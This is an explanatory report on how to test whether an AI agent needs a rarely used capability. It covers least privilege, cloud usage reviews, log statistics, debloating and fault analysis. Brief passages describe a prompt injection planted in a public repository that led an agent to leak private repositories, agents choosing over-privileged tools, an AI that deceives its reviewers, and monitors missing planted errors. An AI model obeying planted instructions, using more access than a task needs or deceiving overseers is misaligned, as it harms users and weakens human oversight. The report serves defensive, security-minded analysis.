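# How to test whether a rarely used capability of an AI agent is needed

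## What does it mean for an agent to require a capability?

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act on other systems, such as by searching files, editing records, restarting servers or sending messages. The people who deploy an agent choose its capabilities, and they often give it more than its daily work uses. Some of the extra capabilities are unnecessary and only increase the damage that a mistake or an attacker could cause. Others, such as restoring a database from a backup or stopping a runaway process, may be used only once or twice a year but matter a great deal on those occasions. Both kinds appear rarely or never in a log of past calls, so anyone who wants to tell them apart first has to define "needed".

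In this report, a capability is something an agent can do because someone has given it a tool, a permission or both. AI researchers often use the word for the skill of the model itself. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access the object named on it, and security specialists still use the word that way. When we test whether a capability is needed, we take the model's skill as given and ask whether the agent needs the access it has been given.

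### Model, harness, tool, permission

Engineers call the software around the model a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent stores its state and when a run stops.

*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) names four elements that every harness must have: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; an interface to tools; some management of the text that enters and leaves the model's working context; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model obeys. Macedo defends the list with a thought experiment, not a measurement, by removing one element at a time. For example, the system answers once and stops without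 the loop, and it cannot access a repository without the tool interface. Removing a single capability and looking at what fails also gives a workable definition of whether an agent needs that capability.

Engineers also use "evaluation harness" to mean the software that runs tests on an agent and grades the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the two senses of "harness" and notes that a test of "an agent" tests the model and its harness together. Any finding about whether an agent needs a capability also applies to that combination. If a team swaps the model or rewrites the harness, the agent may stop needing a tool it used to need, or start needing one it could do without before.

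A tool is a function that the agent can call. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, each tool has a unique name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the parameters it accepts. The model receives these definitions, selects a tool and produces a request to call it, but does not access a database or run the function itself. The client, which is part of the harness, sends the request to a server, which runs the function and returns the result. The client then passes the result to the model, which continues from there.

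Whether the request goes through depends on permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an authorised operation on a resource, such as writing to one particular repository. The software presents a credential, such as a password, key or token, to use the permissions it has been granted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two checks that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether policy allows it. A valid token can prove an agent's identity without entitling the agent to issue a refund.

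An agent's tools don't always match its permissions. An agent may have a restore tool whose credential lacks the right to write to the database, so every call fails. (The Model Context Protocol (2026), a later version of the standard, lets a server avoid this by listing only the tools that the caller's permissions cover.) Or the agent may have the permission but no dedicated tool, and restore the database through a general command line. This is why Parkinson and colleagues work with an agent's *effective authority*, which covers every operation on every resource that the agent can bring about, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. Deleting the restore tool doesn't remove the capability if the agent still has a command line with the same credential.

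### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 statement of the principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. The principle has since become a standard security control. In its catalogue of such controls, NIST, the US standards institute, tells organisations to allow only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". NIST applies this to processes acting on a user's behalf, a description that fits agents well.

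In practice, a study cited by Parkinson and colleagues found that 99.8% of 447,000 workflows (automated scripts) on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privilege than they needed.

Agents add a further difficulty because they choose among their tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) gives the example of two tools that can both complete a task, where one edits a single record and the other edits the whole database. An agent with permission to use both breaks no rule by using the larger one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) calls this over-privileged tool selection and introduces a benchmark to measure it. Parkinson and colleagues report that in 544 scenarios, 6 of the 11 agents on that benchmark chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. Temporary tool failures made such choices more common.

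An agent can call a powerful tool, and succeed with it, without having needed it. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* defines a call to a risky tool as premature if the agent has not yet tried all the standard ones. An agent that turns to the risky tool after every standard one has failed may well need it. Making each tool's privilege visible reduced premature calls on every model where they had occurred at a measurable rate, while irrelevant metadata in the same format had no such effect.

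Whether an agent requires a capability also depends on how broadly its job is defined. A restore tool is unnecessary if the job covers only routine work, but it probably is needed if the job includes keeping the service running. The 1975 design principles allow for access that hardly anyone uses. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates one of them, fail-safe defaults (roughly, no access unless someone has granted it), with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders cannot enter through it and insiders may use it only in an emergency, but this rare use does not mean the shop could do without it.

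### Which part of the capability?

In a hypothetical example, a company's operations agent handles 40,000 tasks a year and completes 90% of them successfully. One of its tools restores a service from a backup. About twice a year, a situation calls for this tool. The outcome is acceptable if the service is running again within an hour, and each miss costs the company $50,000.

Does the agent need the restore tool? The question lumps several things together. Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope and the time and session in which it happens, along with the chain of people and systems behind it and the evidence kept for audit. Microsoft, in guidance on agents from July 2026, likewise advises teams to limit permissions by resource, by data and by operation, and to use different roles or tools for reading and for writing. An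 agent may need a narrow slice at each of these levels and nothing beyond it. For the invented restore tool, the slices might look like this:

| Level | What a restore needs | What the access may also allow |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Restoring from a backup | Deleting backups, if the same package offers it |
| Operation | Reading a backup, writing to the failed service | Changing the backup schedule |
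| Arguments | A recent sound backup of the service that is down | Any backup, over any service |
| Data returned | Whether the restore worked, and from what time | The customer records inside the backup |
| Duration | The hour of the outage | The rest of the year |

The surplus can be large in real systems. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older, broad type of access token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two tools that can read that repository. The surplus can also be harmful. Researchers have reported an attack in which instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A narrower token would have stopped that attack. But the user's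 next task, fixing a failing build, requires write access to the code, so a token limited to what the summary needs would block it.

Limits on arguments are harder to express. An example test in Anthropic's guide requires a customer-support agent to issue a refund of at most 100, which limits one argument of one call. Ordinary credentials are often coarser. Surapani and colleagues note that a permission such as "send email" doesn't specify who may receive the message or what task it serves.

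An agent may also need a capability for only part of a task. In a simulation that Parkinson and colleagues offer purely as an illustration, an agent repairing a build asks for read access, diagnoses the fault, and then asks for write access, which it gives back six minutes later. If it had asked for both at the start, for twenty minutes, it would have had write access for more than three times as long as the repair required.

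### A definition

An agent requires a capability on a given kind of occasion if the probability of an acceptable outcome meets a stated threshold with the capability and falls below that threshold without it. Write *p₁* for the probability with the capability, *p₀* for the probability without it, and *t* for the threshold. The agent requires the capability when

*p₁* ≥ *t* > *p₀*.

An occasion is a situation in which the capability might be needed, whether or not the agent calls it. The definition uses probabilities because an agent's behavior varies between runs. Anthropic notes that an agent may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, and that it may fail a task it passed in the previous run. A single run without the restore tool, whether it succeeds or fails, would therefore be weak evidence about whether the agent needs the tool.

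Suppose the invented company sets *t* at 90%, and its agent gets the service back within the hour 95% of the time with the restore tool and 20% of the time without it. The agent then requires the tool. The *removal effect* is the difference between the two probabilities, here 75 percentage points. It measures how much the capability contributes, while the threshold determines whether the agent requires it.

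The main weakness of a definition with a cut-off is that whether a tool counts as required can diverge from how much it helps. If removing the tool lowers the agent's success rate from 91% to 89%, the drop crosses the cut-off and the tool counts as required. A drop from 99% to 91% doesn't cross it, although it is four times as large. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time with the tool and 10% without it, the tool again doesn't count as required, because it doesn't bring the agent up to standard. It may still be needed, since the agent may also lack something else or use the tool badly. If each failure costs $50,000, those 50 points are worth $25,000 on each occasion. It is therefore sensible to report both probabilities along with the verdict.

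The verdict also depends on four choices that somebody has to make.

Whether the agent requires the tool depends first on which occasions the company counts. If it counts all 40,000 tasks as one kind of occasion, the agent succeeds on 36,000 of them, or 90%. If both restores are among those successes and the agent would fail both without the tool, it would then succeed on 35,998 tasks, or 89.995%. With a threshold of 85%, the agent doesn't require the tool, because it meets the threshold either way. With a threshold of exactly 90%, it does, but it also requires any other tool whose loss would make it fail one more task. The average over a year's work is therefore the wrong measure, and a review based on usage counts has a related problem. On outages that call for a restore, the agent succeeds 95% of the time with the tool and 20% without it.

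Whether an agent requires a capability depends just as much on the acceptable outcome. An agent that can rebuild the service by hand in six hours requires the restore tool if the limit is an hour, but perhaps not if the limit is a day. The outcome should also be defined as a state of the world, not as what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The definition shouldn't prescribe the steps either, because every tool used in those steps would then look necessary. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test as written because it found a better solution for the customer through a loophole in the airline's policy.

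Setting the threshold includes deciding whether it applies to each occasion or to a run of them. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. If the operations agent has a 90% chance of handling each of the year's two outages, and the outages are independent, it has an 81% chance of handling both. A company that wants a 90% chance for the whole year needs about 95% per outage, and an agent that comfortably passed a threshold of 90% per outage may only just meet the higher one.

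The last choice is which substitutes to count, meaning other tools, people or procedures that could produce the acceptable outcome without the capability. The agent may not require the tool if an on-call engineer can restore the service in forty minutes, but it still would if it worked alone.

A team that makes the four choices after seeing the results can obtain whichever verdict it wants. Fixing them in writing beforehand removes most of that freedom. Anthropic offers a usable standard for whether the writing is clear enough, which is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. People will still disagree about how reliable the service ought to be, and no definition can settle that. A finding of need also leaves open whether the agent should hold the capability all the time. Parkinson and colleagues say that recurring use is evidence of operational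 need, not evidence that permanent access is safe.

### Task, duty and convenience

In the simplest case, an agent requires a capability because it cannot finish a task without it. The coding assistant that has to repair a failing build needs write access to the code. With only read access, it can diagnose the fault and describe a fix, but if the task requires a repaired build in the repository, *p₀* is close to zero unless someone else applies the fix.

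Other capabilities serve to fulfill a duty, such as stopping a process, reporting a problem to a person, or restoring data. For example, an agent may be copying customer records to a new system when the copying job starts to overwrite good records with bad ones. A tool that halts the job prevents the copy from finishing, so it would score as useless or harmful on a test that counted only completed migrations. The definition still works with a different occasion and acceptable outcome. The occasion is now a job that is destroying data, and the acceptable outcome is that the job stops before the damage passes a stated limit and a responsible person is told.

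NIST's guidance supports this wider reading because it refers to duties, missions and business functions as well as tasks. Surapani and colleagues say that a person should be able to intervene while an agent's work is still running and contest the result afterwards. Such intervention is much less likely if the agent works unobserved and has no way to report trouble. The wider reading also covers the restore tool in the invented company. Nearly all of the 40,000 tasks succeed without it, but the company keeps it because someone has to bring the service back.

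But a duty does not automatically fall on the agent. Microsoft advises teams to practise disabling an agent's identity, replacing its credentials and rolling back its changes, and to test these procedures as they test the reliability of features. People need to be able to disable an agent, but it would be odd to conclude that the agent itself requires that capability. So anyone who claims there is a duty should specify who has it, when it applies and what standard they must meet. Otherwise, people could justify keeping every permission the agent has ever had by saying they might need it in an emergency.

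A capability is merely convenient when the agent meets the threshold without it and having it only saves time or effort. For example, an agent can correct one customer's address with a tool that edits single records. A tool that edits the whole database would also work, and might save a step if there were five addresses to correct, but the agent does not require it for either job. A convenient capability can become necessary when the task changes. If the same agent had to correct 5,000 addresses in ten minutes, it might no longer meet the threshold by editing one record at a time.

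## Why does frequency of use not settle the question?

The usual way to find surplus permissions is to compare those an account holds with those it has used recently, and to treat the unused ones as candidates for removal. Google and Amazon both offer software that does this for accounts on their cloud services, including those that agents run under. The method is good at finding permissions nobody needs, but for most of the year it will also flag a restore tool that an agent calls only twice a year.

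### How a usage review works

Google's recommender works on roles, which are named bundles of permissions. The procedure in Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* comes down to five steps:

1. The recommender lists the permissions in an account's role.
2. It checks which of them the account used in the last 90 days, or since the account received the role if that was more recent.
3. A machine-learning model picks out unused permissions that the account will probably need anyway.
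4. If there is still a surplus, the recommender proposes removing the role or replacing it with a smaller one.
5. An administrator accepts or dismisses the proposal. Nothing changes automatically.

By default, Google waits for 90 days of data before it recommends anything. Administrators can shorten the wait to 60 or 30 days for roles on a project, though Google warns that the recommendations may then be less accurate.

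*Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes a similar procedure from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The software compares each account's permissions with 90 days of its activity log, a period that customers cannot change. It flags unused roles, access keys, passwords and individual permissions, repeats the check every 24 hours, and closes a finding if the account starts using the permission again. It can also draft a replacement policy that keeps only the permissions in use. If the invented company from the previous section last restored a service five months ago, the draft would leave out the restore permission.

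Google counts a permission as used even when a program only tests whether an account holds it. A nightly script that tested all of an agent's permissions could therefore make them all look active. An agent may also call a tool often without needing it.

### How much an empty log proves

Suppose that the occasions for a restore arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. The number in any period then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none in *T* years, at an average of *λ* a year, is

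*P*(none) = *e*^(−*λT*).

The invented company has about two such outages a year, or about 0.49 in 90 days. The exponent is therefore −0.49, and the probability of no outage in that period is 61%. At one outage a year, it is 78%. So a review of the last 90 days is more likely than not to find no occasion when the agent could have needed the tool.

We can also reverse the calculation to find which rates an empty log rules out. At about 12 occasions a year, a 90-day log would still be empty 5% of the time. So at 95% confidence, an empty 90-day log rules out only rates above about one occasion a month. The table gives the corresponding limits for other lengths of log.

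| Length of log | Chance it is empty at one occasion a year | Chance it is empty at two a year | Highest yearly rate that an empty log leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 92% | 85% | 36 |
| 90 days | 78% | 61% | 12 |
| 1 year | 37% | 14% | 3 |
| 3 years | 5% | 0.2% | 1 |

The company needs a year and a half of logs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one occasion if there are two a year, and three years of logs if there is one.

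Repeated reviews increase the risk of removing a needed tool if the company acts on each one. At two outages a year, the chance that at least one of four consecutive 90-day windows has no outage is about 98%. A company that removed every permission unused in the previous 90 days would therefore almost certainly remove the restore tool within a year.

Real occasions don't always arrive at random. Outages may come in clusters, for example when one faulty update causes several, and then empty windows are more common than in the table. Other needs follow a calendar. A task that runs on the same date every year falls outside a 90-day window about 75% of the time. Even the permission for a quarterly task could be flagged as unused shortly before the agent needs it again if a daily check uses a 90-day window, because 92 days pass between 1 July and 1 October.

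Keeping longer logs helps only if the agent and its job stay the same, and within three years a team will probably have replaced the model or rewritten the harness. Pooling the logs of similar agents is quicker. If ten agents do the same job and each has two occasions a year to use the capability, the group has twenty, and fewer than 1% of 90-day windows for the whole group would contain none. This assumes that their outages are independent, which they won't be if all ten depend on the same database.

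The log records when the agent called the tool, but not when the tool was needed. If it contains no restores, there may have been no outage, or the agent may have failed to call the tool during one.

### What the vendors add to the count

Google's engineers knew that a 90-day window could be too short to capture every need. *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender* (Wang and Yadav, 2019) gives two examples: work that stops while someone is on vacation, and scheduled jobs that run very infrequently. The model in step 3 of Google's procedure is meant to account for such needs.

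The model learns mainly from which permissions people tend to use together and how Google's staff have grouped permissions into standard roles. If many users who use permissions A and B also use C, the model will suggest C for a new user who has used only A and B. Grouping permissions in the same role suggests that they belong to the same work. The model also compares permission names, so it treats two operations on the same database service as similar. The recommender then looks for the least permissive role, or set of roles, that covers both the permissions the account has used and those the model predicts.

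This should work well for a permission that is rare for one user but common across Google's customers, and less well for one that is rare everywhere. Before training the model, Google discards usage patterns that are too uncommon across its cloud, to protect customers' privacy, and emergency operations are likely to be among them. The standard roles may make up for some of this, for instance if one includes both reading a backup and restoring it. But the model still only predicts which permissions tend to go together, so it doesn't estimate how often the agent would fail without one.

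AWS lets customers exclude accounts and roles from its analysis of unused access. *Customize the scope of IAM Access Analyzer unused access analysis* describes an imaginary company with too many unused-access findings to deal with. Its security team excludes the accounts that people use for experiments and the roles that the team uses for auditing and incident response. Excluding one experimental account reduces the findings from 251 to 194. The team excludes the security roles by their tag, a label that administrators attach to them.

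The exemption depends on the roles' purpose, which the team can decide without looking at the log. Microsoft similarly says that credentials for emergency accounts, which administrators use when nobody can sign in normally, must not expire or be removed automatically for lack of use. It also tells customers to test at least every 90 days that the accounts can sign in and perform administrative tasks.

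Surplus permissions inside an exempt role will never appear in the findings. AWS suggests revisiting exclusions when policies change. Drills also complicate the count. If the invented company practised a restore every quarter, the log would show regular use and the permission would pass the review, although a drill shows only that the tool works.

For agents, AWS recommends both automated analysis of permissions and periodic review by people. Automation can scan every agent's role daily, but according to AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, it cannot supply context such as whether an unused permission is still needed for upcoming work. AWS recommends frequent reviews for high-risk agents, such as those that can write to production data, and lists reviewing permissions only once a year as a common mistake. Frequent reviews can help catch surplus access early,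 but they also mean that an agent with a powerful restore tool will come up for review often, usually with no recorded use of the tool, so reviewers need to know what it is for.

### How well past use predicts later use

In *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, Sanders and Yue (2019) tested policies based on past use against people's later actions. They used 16 months of logs from a software company, containing 4.7 million actions by 38 users across 77 AWS services. The company had an "allow all" style of policy, so the logs showed what people did when permissions rarely blocked them.

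Sanders and Yue divided the logs into observation periods and operation periods. An algorithm wrote a policy from the actions in an observation period, and they scored the policy on the operation period that came immediately afterwards. They kept the events in order because people's work changes. An employee who moves to a new position, for example, will need different permissions from then on. Every possible action then falls into one cell of this table:

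| | Someone attempts the action in the operation period | Nobody attempts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy allows it** | Correct grant | Excess privilege |
| **Policy denies it** | Missing privilege | Correct denial |

Two rates summarized the errors. The true positive rate is the proportion of actions in the later log that the policy would have allowed, so missing privileges lower it. The false positive rate is the proportion of possible but unused actions that the policy allowed, so excess privileges raise it.

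Policies based on longer observation periods generally blocked fewer of the actions that people later took, but also allowed more that they didn't take. The effect was small for the paper's own algorithm. On a score that combines the two rates, where 1 is perfect, it got 0.9963 with 7 days of observation, 0.9993 with 30 days and 0.9987 with 60.

They also tested a simpler method, closer to an ordinary usage review, that grants the permissions people exercised during the observation period. The only way to trade missing privileges against excess ones was to vary the length of that period, from 3 to 120 days. This method scored 0.9269. Their algorithm correctly granted more with 30 days of data than the simpler method did with 120, because it uses patterns in who does what, from where and to which kind of resource, and so can allow actions that nobody has yet taken.

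We can't conclude that 30 days of logs are enough for a restore tool. The true positive rate counts every event in the log, so it mostly reflects common actions. If each of the invented company's 40,000 yearly tasks left one event in the log, and a policy blocked only the two restores, the policy's true positive rate would be 99.995%.

The score also equates need with use. In the slides for their talk, Sanders and Yue define excess privileges as "granted but unused". A restore permission that nobody uses during the operation period therefore counts as an error, and a policy that drops it scores slightly better. The score is a reasonable measure of how well a policy fits everyday work, but it cannot show whether an emergency permission is unneeded.

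*Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018), an earlier study of 5.2 million log entries, described the problem as a balance between the security risk of excess privilege and the effort of correcting missing privilege. For most office work, that effort is a fair measure of the harm, because someone who cannot open a file asks for access and gets it later that day. But in an outage that has to end within an hour, getting the permission back could take the whole hour.

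It is also unclear whether the results carry over to AI agents. The 2019 study left out software accounts because they behaved so consistently that a good policy could be written from their logs alone. Those accounts presumably ran fixed programs. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its logs may be more like the varied human logs, which Sanders and Yue found harder to write policies from.

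### Reading the code

For ordinary software, a reviewer can also read the source code, which includes branches that have not run yet and so do not appear in a log of what the program did. If a program restores a backup whenever a database check fails, that instruction is in the code even if the check has never failed.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, used source code to measure surplus permissions in 789 applications built on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. They point out that log-based methods miss code paths that nothing has triggered. Their tool, PrivLess, finds each function in an application and traces the other code it calls. It collects every request this code makes to a cloud service and looks up the permission each request requires in a table the researchers compiled from AWS's software and documentation. It then compares the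 required permissions with those the developer granted. Some needs, such as writing to a log, don't appear as explicit requests, so PrivLess adds back certain granted permissions that fit the function's other activity.

The developers had granted 538,390 permissions, and PrivLess found that the applications required 1,896. A minority of very broad grants accounts for much of that gap. Applications that used wildcards, such as an entry allowing every action on a storage service, held an average of 2,878 permissions, compared with 15 for the rest. The median application held 9 and required 1. Overall, 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they required.

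Yeboah-Duako and Datta also checked whether the reduced permissions were sufficient. They chose five applications, one of which they could not deploy, and ran the functions of the other four with the original and the reduced permissions. Of 31 functions, 29 behaved the same way in a local imitation of AWS. On AWS itself 21 did, and deployment problems blocked most of the rest. They found one failure caused by the reduction, which happened because PrivLess had missed a request made by a third-party component that the function relied on. These results are encouraging for ordinary operation, but to learn whether a recovery branch still had the permissions it needed, the testers would also have to cause the failure it recovers from.

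The method is much less helpful for deciding which tools an agent needs. Because the harness runs whichever tool the model calls, the code usually has no line that makes the agent restore the database if a check fails. The code shows that the agent can call the restore tool, but the same is true of every other tool it has, so an analysis that keeps everything the agent could call will keep them all.

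Ordinary programs also sometimes make choices at run time, and these cause errors in similar tools. A Java program, for instance, can choose which code to load while it is running. *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools* (2025) tested three tools that remove unneeded code, using 59 small test cases. All three removed code that the programs required, and all made errors when programs loaded code this way. Such loading is only one of Java's many features, but an agent makes nearly all of its choices at run time.

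Reading code is still useful inside a tool. The restore tool's code may show that it reads backups and writes to the failed service but never changes the backup schedule. The company can then remove the permission to change the schedule without waiting for logs. This doesn't work for a general command line, which will run whatever the agent types. Similarly, PrivLess can miss requests from ordinary programs that bypass AWS's standard software libraries.

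### What happened when engineers removed rarely run code

Software engineers have tried something close to a usage review on programs, a practice they call debloating. Some debloating tools run a program on a set of tests, record which code ran and delete much of the rest. Others analyze the code without running it and delete what they can prove is unnecessary.

*Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such tools with careful manual work. For each of 11 programs, two researchers independently decided which code a chosen feature needed, and their decisions agreed closely. The team then counted how much needed code each tool had removed and how much surplus it had kept. The averages for the seven tools they could measure this way are below. The figures for the first four tools count lines of code and those for the last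 three count whole functions, so the two groups are only roughly comparable.

| Tool | Basis for removal | Needed code removed | Surplus code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | Test runs | 71% | 9% |
| Chisel | Test runs | 73% | 10% |
| Cov | Test runs | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | Test runs and code analysis | 29% | 57% |
| LMCAS | Code analysis | 5% | 85% |
| Trimmer | Code analysis | 6% | 66% |
| OCCAM | Code analysis | 0% | 80% |

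In the worst case, Blade removed 94% of the lines that one program needed. Much of the code wrongly removed by the tools based on test runs was for handling errors. In mkdir, which creates directories, Cov deleted the code that reports when the operating system cannot create one. To trigger that code, a tester would have to cause a fault in the system itself, for example by simulating a faulty disk. Bilal and colleagues say that more tests of the usual kind would not have helped, because those tests vary only what the user types.

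Other deletions had worse results. The program uniq, which filters out repeated lines, normally prints a message and stops if the user supplies too many file names. Three of the tools removed that check, after which uniq could loop forever. Blade also removed a safeguard from rm, the program that deletes files. The safeguard keeps rm from following references back to the current directory and the one above it. When Blade ran its tests, the altered program deleted a system directory and crashed the environment Blade was running in.

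Earlier work supports this, although not all the failures it reports involve rarely run code. *Coverage-Based Debloating for Java Bytecode* (2020) tested Java libraries, after code had been removed from them, on programs that depended on them. Among the programs whose tests used the library, 18.5% no longer passed. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) tried ten tools on 20 programs and found that only 13% of attempts produced a sound and robust result. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that the tests and settings people give these tools usually describe a program working as intended, so the tools can remove code that handles exceptional events. One remedy it describes is Ancile, a tool that deliberately keeps the error handlers a program can reach. AWS's imaginary company similarly exempted its incident-response roles.

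Removing a permission from an agent is less dangerous than deleting lines of code from a program. When an agent lacks a permission, the cloud service refuses the call, and an administrator can see the refusal and restore the permission. A program with a missing check may keep running and do damage. A log of real work will also contain some failures that a set of tests leaves out. The debloating results also depend on the researchers' view that error handling is needed, and someone who considered error messages dispensable would count fewer mistakes. But the deletions in uniq and rm were harmful by any standard, and they rested on the same inference as a usage review, that what has not run is not needed.

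### What usage counts are good for

The usage test takes little work, because the cloud provider already keeps the log. It covers every permission an account holds, while a removal test takes effort for each capability and each kind of occasion. It is also right about most of the permissions it flags. If an agent used 30 of its 200 permissions in the last 90 days and will need 4 of the other 170 on some rare occasion, about 98% of the unused permissions are unneeded. But the four exceptions may include permissions to restore a backup and stop a runaway process, and a reviewer can't identify them from the log. A sensible reviewer would remove the obvious surplus and look more closely at any permission that might matter in an emergency.

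The same kind of count can reveal whole agents that nobody uses. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports figures from the 2026 threat report by Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through a web address that did not verify the sender.

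These are a vendor's figures about its own customers, and other companies may have fewer forgotten agents. Some of the agents run on weekly, monthly or quarterly schedules. A quarterly agent can go 92 days between runs, so it could be among the 76% while working as intended. The 180-day figure of 44% is better evidence of abandonment because it would exclude quarterly agents, although it could still include an agent that runs once a year. Arrakis's chief executive says nobody removes these agents because, in most companies, nobody owns them. An owner could say whether an agent is waiting for its yearly task or has been forgotten.

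## Which situations call for the capability, and what does failure cost?

If a log cannot show whether an agent will need a capability, someone has to work out in advance which situations would require it. Safety engineers have long faced this problem with aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, which have relief valves and backup pumps that are rarely used. They list what could go wrong and what would prevent or limit each failure. By the same method, a failure calls for an agent's restore tool if restoring a backup would limit the damage.

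Three methods can produce such a list. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts of a system, a fault tree starts from a bad outcome, and system-theoretic process analysis starts from the actions that keep the system under control.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, analysts go through a system part by part and consider how each part could fail. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) gives a general procedure in six steps. The invented company could apply it to the database behind its service:

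1. List what the system has to do. The database has to store orders and return them on request.
2. List the ways each part could fail to do its job, which engineers call failure modes. The database could return corrupted records.
3. Find the causes. A faulty update could have damaged the records.
4. Trace the effects, first nearby and then on the whole system. The checkout page stops working, and then the service goes down.
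5. Score each failure for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
6. Propose actions that would prevent the failure or make up for it. The agent could restore the last sound backup.

The capability appears in step 6 even if no one has ever used it. But the multiplication in step 5 can push rare emergencies down the list. On the usual scale of 1 to 10, a database failure scored 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 3 for detection gets 54, while a minor formatting error scored 3, 9 and 3 gets 81. A team looking for rarely used capabilities should therefore also sort the list by severity alone.

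The scores may be little more than guesses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that has learned in training to deceive its human reviewers. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic but can describe the likelihood only as "low but non-zero".

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* is the best-known application of FMEA to agents. The company's red team, which attacks Microsoft's products to find weaknesses, analyzed both existing agents and designs it expected to see in future. The team started from failures it had found in Microsoft's agents, then had other groups in the company review the list and interviewed outside developers (*New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025).

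The list needed revising within about a year. Microsoft's red team reports in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) that twelve months of attacks on deployed agents confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others. The team added seven categories, including one for agents that operate a computer through its screen, which the first version had not covered separately. The invented company should expect to revise its own list in a similar way, especially if it gives the agent new kinds of work.

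Even a careful list of failure types can miss a common one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined Who&When, a collection of agent failures. In 45% of the hand-crafted cases, the model provider's content filter had crashed the run, and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Existing lists had no entry for this.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a version of FMEA for AI that covers four levels of failure: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network and organization around it. The typical controls they name for a faulty loop, such as one that keeps retrying a failed step, include rollback and escalation to a person. They also list kill switches for agents that exceed their authority and, for networks of agents, circuit breakers, which cut off a failing part before it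 brings down others. A usage review would flag capabilities like these. The paper does not test whether teams that use the four levels find more failures.

FMEA's severity grades can also help a team decide which failures to examine first. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran an early-stage auditing agent 220 times on synthetic documents and graded the problems their monitors found. Fixed rules sent 10,210 marginal findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people. But the monitors could not tell runs with deliberately planted errors from clean runs, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. A company that builds its list of occasions only from its monitors' reports could miss some for the same reason.

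FMEA's main weakness is that it follows one failure at a time. Ericson (1999), in training slides, calls it a "bottom up single thread analysis". Many emergencies happen only when two or three things go wrong together, such as a corrupted database on a night when no engineer is on duty.

### Fault trees

Fault trees can represent such combinations. Under the definition in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Fault tree*, the analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to the equipment failures and human errors that could produce it. The analyst joins these causes with AND where all must happen and OR where any one is enough.

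The result is a set of combinations that lead to the top event. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, part of the manual for a reliability program, defines a minimal cut set as a combination that causes the top event but would no longer do so if any one of its events were left out. If the top event is that the invented company's service stays down for more than an hour, two minimal cut sets might be:

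- An update corrupts the data, no engineer is on duty, and the agent cannot restore a backup.
- An update corrupts the data, and the backup is corrupted too.

Without the restore tool, the third event in the first combination is certain, so a bad update at night is enough to cause a long outage. The second combination causes a long outage whether or not the agent has the tool, so the company would have to protect its backups to prevent it.

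Engineers developed fault trees in the American aerospace and missile programs of the early 1960s. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, recount that an early calculation for the Apollo program gave an unacceptably low probability of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back. The result discouraged NASA from making such calculations, and the agency relied on FMEA and other methods without probabilities until after the Challenger accident in 1986. They add that a combination of common, nearly harmless events can cause a severe accident and is often more dangerous than a single rare event.

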